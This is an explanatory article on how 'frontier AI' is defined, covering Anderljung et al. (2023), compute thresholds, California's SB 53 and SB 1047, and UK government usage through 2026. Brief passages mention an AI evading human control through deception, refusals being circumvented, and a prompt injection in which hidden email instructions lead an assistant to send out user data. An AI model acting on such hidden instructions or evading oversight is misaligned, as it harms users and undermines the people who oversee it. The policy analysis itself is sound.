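# Defining frontier AI by today's most advanced models: Anderljung et al. (2023) and UK government usage

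## How the 2023 paper defined frontier AI

"Frontier AI" is a common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have used the term for models they think need their own safety rules. Such rules have to state which models they cover, so that developers can tell whether a planned model will be covered and regulators can check. This is difficult because a model that leads the field one year can be ordinary the next.

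The models in question are foundation models, which are trained on broad data, such as a large collection of web text, and which developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Training a foundation model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so it is tempting to use training compute as a proxy for capability.

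A fixed threshold classifies models by the number of operations used to train them. California adopted one in September 2025 with SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier-relative definition sets no number and compares each model with the most advanced models at the time. The two definitions can classify the same model differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so those models do not exceed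 California's threshold. A rule for any model more capable than everything already on the market would have covered the ones that advanced the state of the art, regardless of training compute, but it would not cover an equally capable model that a slower company released a year later.

California's definition uses a fixed number to approximate a comparison with other models. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier.

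### Comparative definitions in mid-2023

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had already defined the frontier by comparison with other models in May 2023, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Under their definition, which they called loose, a frontier model is "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and also differs from other models in scale, design or its mix of capabilities and behaviours.

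Capability matters because a more capable model succeeds at more tasks, which opens more ways to do harm. Shevlane and colleagues add that extreme harm is hard to cause, and that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail at it. Novelty matters because researchers understand a new kind of model less well. A near-copy of a leading model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however capable it is. Shevlane and colleagues also concede in a footnote that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

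The White House used a stricter comparison in July 2023, when several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) limits the promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its scope clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models a new one would have to beat, but gives no method for measuring "overall more powerful". The clause determined which new models the companies promised to attack in tests before release, protect against theft and describe in public reports. It exempted every model then on the market and, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted within days, any future model that only equalled the best of them.

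*Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), from a further round of commitments that September, instead compares a new model with the most advanced model the same company has produced. Each new best model from a company well behind the leaders would therefore be in scope, even if it were weaker than GPT-4. This version is easier to apply because a company can test both models in-house, but it has little to do with where the industry's frontier lies.

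On 26 July 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced the Frontier Model Forum together with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards, defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that could handle many kinds of task and had abilities beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy such models. Read literally, this is awkward, because a deployed model is itself one of the existing models and so cannot exceed them all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now has a looser test, under which a general-purpose model counts if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum describes this as deliberately broader than the current state of the art, to include more organisations that could contribute.

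Small differences in wording change which models count as frontier AI. A hypothetical model from August 2023 with a new design and exactly GPT-4's abilities would have been on the frontier under Shevlane and colleagues' definition, but not under the July White House clause or the Forum's original wording. Concern about danger motivated all of these definitions, but none requires a model to be dangerous, because each classifies a model by how it compares with other models.

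### The paper and its argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, did more than any other paper to make danger part of the definition. Its 24 authors came from AI laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft), universities (among them Harvard, Toronto and Cambridge) and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution. Seven of them had also worked with Shevlane on the May paper. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply that the individuals or their employers endorse every claim. The definition was one of the points on which the authors disagreed.

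Anderljung and colleagues argue that three problems set frontier models apart from most other software, one of which they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers hold that the jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. For example, the answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. Abilities also grow after release, when users fine-tune a model, connect it to tools or find better ways of prompting it, and testing before release can miss these gains.

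The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An outsider can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading the inbox to send out the user's data. And many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda.

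Frontier models can also proliferate. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, which meant far more people could misuse one than build one. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. Even without a leaked copy, rivals often reproduce or improve on a new result within one or two years.

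Anderljung et al. (2023) conclude that rules about use in sensitive settings, such as policing or power grids, would come too late for some of the most severe risks, so regulation has to begin while a developer is still building the model. This shapes the definition because somebody must decide whether a model is covered before anyone knows what it can do.

### A definition based on danger

For the purposes of the paper, frontier AI models are "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The harm in view is significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through deliberate misuse or by accident. The authors admit that it is unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should lie, and they give four examples of what might cross it:

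- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with very little instruction from a user;
- offensive cyber abilities of an unprecedented kind that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception and concealment.

Anderljung et al. later narrow the idea, saying that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Risk also depends on society's defences, so the same capability might be dangerous one year and tolerable some years later. These considerations don't depend on how the model ranks among its rivals.

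The word "could" lets the definition include models that have not been shown to be dangerous. Many of the safeguards that Anderljung et al. propose, such as risk assessments and tests for dangerous abilities, come before anyone has established that a model is dangerous. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply these safeguards only after the danger they are meant to detect had been established. By the paper's own assessment, it would also have covered no deployed foundation model at the time, since none yet appeared to pose severe risks of the kind it meant. The drawback of "could" is that applying the definition requires a forecast, and the Unexpected Capabilities Problem is the claim that such forecasts are unreliable.

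The definition excludes narrow models, even some that are clearly dangerous. Anderljung et al. cite a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it to look for toxic molecules. They leave such systems to more targeted laws, arguing that someone who builds a model to find poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it, which makes it easier to hold that person liable. The developer of a foundation model, by contrast, may not know what the model has learned. A foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in a single narrow field.

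Anderljung et al. define frontier AI by possible danger, and use the state of the art only to guess which models might be dangerous. The models of 2023 were already very capable, and nobody could say when dangerous abilities would arrive. Anderljung et al. therefore argue that regulators would be prudent to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art foundation models could have them. To find those models, regulators might begin with training runs that use a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any previous run, and Anderljung et al. mention an estimate of 10^26 FLOP.

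Both links can break, and Anderljung et al. expected them to. Better data or algorithms can produce a leading model without record compute, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 show. As regulators identify systems with dangerous capabilities, they will also learn to recognise training runs likely to produce the same capabilities in models well behind the state of the art. For example, if a leading model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a cheap model from a minor company may be able to do the same two years later. The cheap model would be frontier AI under the paper's definition, provided that the ability still adds to the risk, but not under a purely comparative definition. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, which finds that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

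### The alternative that some authors preferred

Basing the definition on danger ties regulation to its purpose, public safety. The drawback, which Anderljung et al. acknowledge in their section on uncertainties, is that someone must estimate how likely a model is to have dangerous capabilities before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Without a finished model to test, a developer and a regulator could disagree about that estimate in good faith.

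Some of the paper's authors therefore preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, which wouldn't require anyone to judge danger first. This definition would depend on what a developer is trying to do, and it would need a practical measure. The paper suggests checking whether a model uses more training compute than systems already deployed. A developer could do this before training, based on the planned design and resources, if the compute used for rival systems was known. But the measure would miss a developer who gets ahead with less compute by using better methods, and it would cover a model trained with record compute that turned out to be harmless. The UK government's wording in autumn 2023 also compared models with existing ones, covering those that "match or exceed" the most advanced one, according to the law firm Bristows' *The AI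 Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023).

Anderljung and colleagues write that their main definition is not precise enough for regulation. They add that deciding the exact scope of the rules is not their role and requires input from a wider range of people. In an appendix, they consider several ways to make the definition precise enough for law and find none fully satisfying.

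## The paper's options for a legal definition

Appendix A of Anderljung et al. (2023) calls frontier AI a "dynamic category". Better defences can take a model out of the category, and a better understanding of the risks can change the threshold for inclusion. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) expect this understanding to raise the threshold if regulators start out cautious, since some of the models covered will turn out to be harmless. Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so smaller training runs can produce dangerous abilities.

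### Tests for a definition

Most of the appendix's tests come from earlier work by one of the paper's authors. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A legal definition should be:

- not over-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the law's purpose;
- not under-inclusive, meaning that it doesn't miss cases that do need it;
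- precise, so that it is clear whether a particular case falls under it;
- understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge;
- practicable, so that someone can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have;
- flexible enough to cope with technical progress.

Precision and understandability have the strongest basis in law. In the United States, a law violates due process if it is so vague that ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as good practice.

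Anderljung and colleagues add their own requirement that a developer be able to tell before training whether the rules cover a planned model, since the rules could apply to training as well as release. This favours definitions based on the planned data, algorithms and compute over those based on features of the finished model, such as its test scores. The Unexpected Capabilities Problem makes this requirement hard to meet.

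Two other terms in the paper's main definition also need to be more precise. For "foundation model", a regulator could ask whether the training data covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a large web crawl would but a set of weather records would not. If that is too vague, the regulator could instead list model designs or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics.

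An expert regulator could maintain and revise a list of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Anderljung et al. worry that such a list might be too rigid to keep up with AI progress and might keep growing, which they call "regulatory creep". Legislators could restrain the regulator by naming factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm a model would add, but estimating these would be very difficult and contentious.

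A legal definition would also have to specify which planned models "could" be dangerous. The appendix has three main ideas for doing this but doesn't recommend any of them outright.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest option is to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. Compute tracks capability, so Anderljung and colleagues think it probably also tracks the chance of dangerous abilities. A single number is objective and easy to understand. Developers can also tell before training whether a model will be covered, because they plan the compute for a large run carefully, for technical and financial reasons. The threshold also mostly spares developers who could not afford to comply. By the paper's estimate, training with 10^26 FLOP would have cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone.

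The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is its inflexibility. The paper cites *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months. If training foundation models becomes more efficient in a similar way, a fixed threshold will become more under-inclusive every year.

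A compute threshold also leaves a loophole, because one developer could openly release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and another could then train it past the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some minimal requirements for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, those requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP.

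### A falling threshold

A regulator could lower the threshold from time to time. Heim and Koessler point out that the US executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act both left updates to officials. Anderljung and colleagues instead suggest a formula that would lower the threshold based on how new models perform on standard benchmarks. They compare this to the many dollar amounts in US law that rise with the consumer price index so that their practical effect stays the same.

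The paper sets no rate, so these figures are only illustrative. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is 10^26 divided by g^t. After three years, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency doubles each year, and to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it grows sixfold each year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimated how much extra compute raises capability within a family of models that share a training recipe, and counted any improvement beyond that as algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on the family used. It is fourfold a year with Meta's Llama 2 models and twentyfold with its Llama 3.1 models.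 Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2-fold | round number for illustration | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 4-fold | Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
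| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 1.25 × 10^22 |

The choice between two Llama families changes the threshold by a factor of 125 in three years. The analogy with inflation is weakest here because AI capability has no equivalent of the consumer price index, an official statistic with a settled method. Heim and Koessler considered a related measure, "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for algorithmic efficiency. They advised regulators not to use it yet, partly because experts disagree about which performance measure to use and when to apply it. Companies could also game some of the measures by making their models underperform.

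A falling threshold would still pass the ex ante test, provided the law specified which day's figure applied to a training run that takes months. But it would lose one of the fixed threshold's main advantages, which is that it spares small developers. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, then 4.6 × 10^23 costs about $460,000 at the same price per operation, which many start-ups could afford. Heim and Koessler describe a possible dilemma in which lowering the threshold as efficiency improves keeps the law aimed at the same abilities but burdens many more small developers. They add that the threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, since better defences might justify a slower fall or even a rise.

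A falling threshold changes over time, as a frontier-relative definition does, but it is meant to stay at one level of ability, whatever the leading models can do. A threshold that followed the largest training run would have risen, since training compute had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, it would climb from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three years, more than 10,000 times the level that a threshold falling sixfold a year would reach in the same period.

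California came close to testing this approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second part would have covered efficient models without a formula, but lawmakers had removed it by June. The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It adjusted the dollar figure for inflation but not the number of operations. As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to meet the definition would have risen in practice.

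### Comparison with known-safe models

The remaining idea is to compare a planned model with the most capable model shown not to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The reasoning is that a model that should perform worse than this one probably isn't dangerous either. The law would cover only models that exceed the known-safe one.

Four invented models show how this would work, with capability scored from 0 to 100:

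1. Alder scores 40, and tests have shown that it is safe. Nobody has cleared a more capable model, so the line is at 40.
2. A developer plans Birch and expects a score of 55. The law covers Birch, so the developer has to test it, and the tests find nothing dangerous. The line rises to 55. A rival that is planning a model with an expected score of 50 no longer has to comply.
3. Another developer builds Cedar, which scores 70. Testers find that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Cedar is not known to be safe, so the line stays at 55.
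4. Two years later the best models score 90, and a small company plans Dogwood, with an expected score of 65. Dogwood is far behind the frontier, but the law still covers it, because nobody has shown that a model this capable is safe.

As long as every leading model passes its tests, the known-safe comparison sets the legal threshold at the frontier. The law then covers only models that would advance the frontier, as it would under a frontier-relative definition. The two definitions differ once a model fails, because a frontier-relative definition would not cover Dogwood.

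This option suits the paper's purpose better than the other two because the line depends on evidence about danger. Anderljung and colleagues like that it would update quickly and would narrow the law as regulators learn more. But the option assumes that danger rises with general capability. Suppose a model that scores 75 passes its tests because its developer left biology out of the training data. The line would rise to 75, and a second Cedar would be exempt. A regulator could prevent this by never setting the line above the score of the weakest model found to be dangerous.

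The paper's own objections concern the word "expected". If one model uses more compute and data but another has a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset, a regulator who sees only the plans can't easily tell which will be more capable. A new model might be risky merely because it differs from the known-safe one, so the regulator would need to tell trivial changes from important ones. The information needed for that may be highly sensitive and hard to interpret. The safety of the known-safe model is also uncertain. Heim and Koessler note that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, so tests may clear dangerous models.

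Elsewhere in the paper, Anderljung and colleagues use a version of the comparison that is easier to measure. They suggest a safety standard of avoiding large jumps in capability, which a regulator could define as a multiple of the compute used for the largest known-safe model, adjusted for efficiency. For example, if that model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the limit were five times as much, the next model could use up to 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency had doubled, the limit would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could calculate this limit without judging capability, but would need the same uncertain efficiency estimate as for the falling threshold.

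SB 1047 also contained a test similar to the known-safe comparison. Under the June text, a developer could claim an exemption before training if the planned model would be no more capable than one that already had an exemption, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer who made an honest mistake could avoid liability by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied.

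Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption, partly because developers would have to assess a model before it existed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, overstated the problem by calling it a catch-22 in which a developer had to train the model to test it but couldn't train it until it had qualified for the exemption. A developer without an exemption could still train the model after putting the bill's safeguards in place. The committee's point was sounder, and Anderljung and colleagues had raised the same problem a year earlier.

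The comparison is easier to make once a model exists. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), for which Anderljung was a working-group vice-chair, applies to models that the AI Act already covers. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that has signed the code can skip independent outside testing if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. A mistaken comparison could let the company skip that testing, but the Act would still cover the model.

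### The exemption for smaller models

Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition to be over-inclusive, because little is known in advance about what a model will be able to do. They therefore want broad, clear exemptions that developers can rely on before training. They suggest, for example, initially exempting every model trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers would not have to wonder whether the law applied to them.

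The exemption would bring back the fixed threshold and its main weakness. If Dogwood's developer used efficient methods and stayed below 10^26 FLOP, Dogwood would be exempt despite what testers had found in Cedar. Anthropic's models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute than that would also be exempt. Anderljung et al. called the exemption "initial", and a regulator could lower the threshold later, but that would again require estimating how fast efficiency is improving. They found none of their approaches fully satisfying, though they were optimistic that a sufficiently precise definition was possible.

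## How the UK government has used the term since 2023

The UK government made "frontier AI" the subject of the international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It set out the summit's scope that September in an introduction titled *AI Safety Summit*, which defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

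The government wrote that it had built on definitions already used by civil society groups and companies, though it didn't name them. The July 2023 White House clause and the Frontier Model Forum's original wording both required a model to surpass the existing leaders. The government's definition also includes models that "match" the leaders, so it covers the leading models already on the market and any rival that catches up with them.

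"Today's" could refer to the day of publication, which would fix the bar permanently at roughly GPT-4's level, or to the day someone applies the definition, which would raise the bar as the field advances. The government probably meant the latter, since it was still working out where the frontier lay and where it might go next. On that reading, GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but no longer is, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

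### What the summit covered

The government held the summit because of the dangers of AI. It wanted participants to discuss misuse, such as AI that helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It expected the most dangerous capabilities to appear at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in a few cases, in narrow systems built for one kind of task. The summit's scope therefore included narrow AI with potentially dangerous capabilities, but it included general-purpose models only if they were among the most advanced. The government's diagram of the scope left out "sub-frontier" foundation models.

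In October 2023 the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper meant as background for the summit, with a note that it wasn't a statement of policy. It repeats the definition and gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. It does not cover AlphaGo, AlphaFold or the image generator DALL·E 3, because they can't perform as many kinds of tasks. Three months before, the White House had included an earlier version of DALL·E in its list of frontier models.

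The examples suggest that the government did not take "match" to mean strict equality. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and on the much more capable GPT-4 for subscribers. According to the same discussion paper, GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the median. The government may have meant only GPT-4, but it didn't say so.

### Differences from the 2023 paper

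Anderljung et al. (2023) made possible danger part of the definition. The UK government shared their view that danger was most likely at the frontier, but it left danger out of its wording. This changes which models count:

| Model | Anderljung et al.'s main definition | UK wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in October 2023 | Probably not frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| A new leading model that is known to be harmless | Not frontier AI | Frontier AI |
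| A cheap model, well behind the leaders, that can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Frontier AI, if it adds to the risk | Not frontier AI |
| A narrow system that can design toxic molecules | Not frontier AI | Not frontier AI, but within the summit's scope |

The paper's definition includes models that "could" be dangerous, so GPT-4 is only "probably" outside it. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model deployed by then posed severe risks, but they could not have ruled out for certain that GPT-4 was dangerous, because users might still discover new abilities in it.

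The paper lists highly persuasive, personalised disinformation as one of four examples of a capability that might be dangerous enough to meet its definition. But the UK government classed misinformation as a wider societal risk, along with bias and mass automation, and left it to other international and domestic processes. The government also described frontier models as "most often foundation models", which leaves room for other kinds, while the paper limits its definition to foundation models.

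The UK wording includes no test of danger, so it is easier to apply to a finished model. Testers can give the model and its rivals the same tasks. Before training, a developer still has to forecast whether the model will match the leading ones. This is easier than forecasting whether it will be able to help design a weapon because, as the UK government noted in its discussion paper, average performance is more predictable than specific new abilities.

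Improvements made after release, such as better prompts and tools, also affect the definitions differently. If every model improves by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and so does the list of frontier models under the UK wording. But some weaker models may now be able to do something dangerous, and the paper's definition would then include them.

### Voluntary commitments

Being classed as frontier AI had no legal consequences in 2023. Shortly before the summit, the government encouraged "frontier AI organisations" to publish their safety policies, as *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records. This kind of request doesn't need a precise definition, because officials only have to decide which companies to ask, and a company that thinks the label doesn't fit can decline.

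Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more had joined by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The commitments use almost the same definition of frontier AI as the Bletchley summit. They drop the word "today's", which removes the suggestion of a bar fixed in 2023, and they cover "systems" as well as models, so a model and the tools attached to it can count together as frontier AI.

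Whether the Seoul commitments apply to a model depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. For the models covered, each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. A leading model that turns out to be harmless is still covered, but the company has little to do beyond assessing it. Unlike the paper's main definition, this test doesn't require anyone to estimate a model's danger before knowing whether the commitments apply.

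The commitments don't cover dangerous models behind the frontier. Dogwood, the invented model that scored 65 when the best models scored 90, would be outside them even if its developer had signed. Read literally, the commitments don't apply to a signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders until it catches up, although it may choose to do more. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including some not usually ranked among the leaders, such as Naver and G42.

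### The AI Safety Institute

The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test advanced models. AISI's founding document said that it would focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities" and that it was not a regulator. Jade Leung, a lead author of the 2023 paper, later became AISI's chief technology officer.

AISI uses the comparison to decide which models to prioritise for testing. It can't test them all, and those with the highest general capability are a sensible place to look for new dangers. If it misjudges a model's rank, it may waste effort or miss a danger, but it doesn't impose a legal duty on the wrong company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. A report on trends needs the leading models of earlier years as well as current ones, so its "frontier" models were not all at the frontier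 at the same time.

Which models AISI can test before release also depends on access. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists testing "the most advanced AI systems" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He added that the government had been working with AI companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. AISI was then evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a company refused access, AISI would be unable to test its model before release, even if that model were the most advanced in the world.

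AISI's tests measure danger directly. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that AISI had found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. A regulator would need results like this to apply the definition in Anderljung et al. (2023). The UK selects models by comparing them with today's most advanced ones, and AISI then tests how dangerous they are.

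### Plans for a law, 2024 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government came closest to a legal definition in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It said that "highly capable general-purpose AI" might eventually need binding rules, and defined the term with the same "match or exceed" comparison. It suggested that thresholds based on training compute and on tests of capability in areas of particular risk could determine which models a law would cover, and that these thresholds could change as AI advanced.

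This proposal was closer to the paper than the summit wording was. The compute threshold would pass the ex ante test. Capability tests would make the law's scope depend on danger again, but most can only be run on a finished model. The government didn't settle how to combine the two, for instance whether a model below the compute threshold would be covered if it later did well on a test of dangerous abilities.

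Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans, also referred to the developers of the most powerful models. This wording also relies on comparison, but it compares companies, and "handful" suggests that Labour already had particular ones in mind. A law written this way would be simple to apply at first, but it would later need a way to add new companies and remove any that had fallen behind.

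The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reported that the government was drafting a bill to address public-safety concerns about frontier AI, which the institute described as advanced general-purpose AI. The plan lapsed under Keir Starmer, so neither the Conservative thresholds nor Labour's phrase "most powerful" became a legal test.

The question was open again by autumn 2026, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

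### The cyber security bill

The government next tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, on 19 October 2026. The bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

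In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, Smith (2026) interpreted it much more broadly. She argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. On her account, a model and its developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if, say, an energy company or a data centre used the model.

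If Smith is right, the amendment relies on who depends on a model, rather than on a test of danger or a comparison with the leading models. It could cover an old and fairly weak model that helps run a power grid, but would not cover the most capable model in the world if no essential service used it. Anderljung et al. thought rules tied to sensitive uses would come too late for some of the most severe risks, but such rules suit the bill's narrower aim of keeping essential services running.

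The bill had not become law by the end of November. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, the government said it would pass the bill and add a commitment to review whether government services should also be covered.

### The Commons committee's report

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wanted much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require evidence of safety before release and halt deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

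In its summary, the committee uses "frontier" for the most capable models and distinguishes them from conventional tools by their range of uses, which is close to the summit wording. But the first gap it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds, both of which concern danger. The committee also suggested a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to developers regardless of how their models rank in capability, although Parliament would still have to decide which developers owed it.

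The committee was also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are difficult to control after release, and the committee wanted stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed. A purely comparative definition addresses this concern poorly. An open-weight model somewhat behind the leaders might be more dangerous than a leading model kept on its developer's own servers, because the open-weight model's developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards.

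### The government's position in December 2026

Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must remain in control of AI. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI called this highly uncertain. He proposed four principles, including openness about risks and independent checks on developers (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented them as the start of an international conversation ahead of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The principles refer to developers in general and don't specify which models they would cover. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

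On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new UK law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin reported that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator.

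This worry is strongest for a frontier-relative law, which would cover exactly the models that Reynolds was afraid of losing. The evidence for it is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%, and the higher EU figure doesn't show how much a law limited to a few leading models would add. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

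## Objections that the definitions are vague and unpredictable

In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation. Other critics suspected that AI companies liked the term because it would delay regulation and spare the products they already sold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

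Strait's point about existing models was a fair criticism of the definitions that the White House and the Frontier Model Forum used that month, but not of the later UK wording, which also covers models that "match" the most advanced ones. The UK threshold is still designed to move as AI advances. The charge that the term is "undefinable" is more serious, because nobody should owe a legal duty that depends on a term without a workable meaning.

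### What "match" leaves open

The UK wording does not specify which day "today" refers to, which capabilities must match, how close the match must be, or who measures it.

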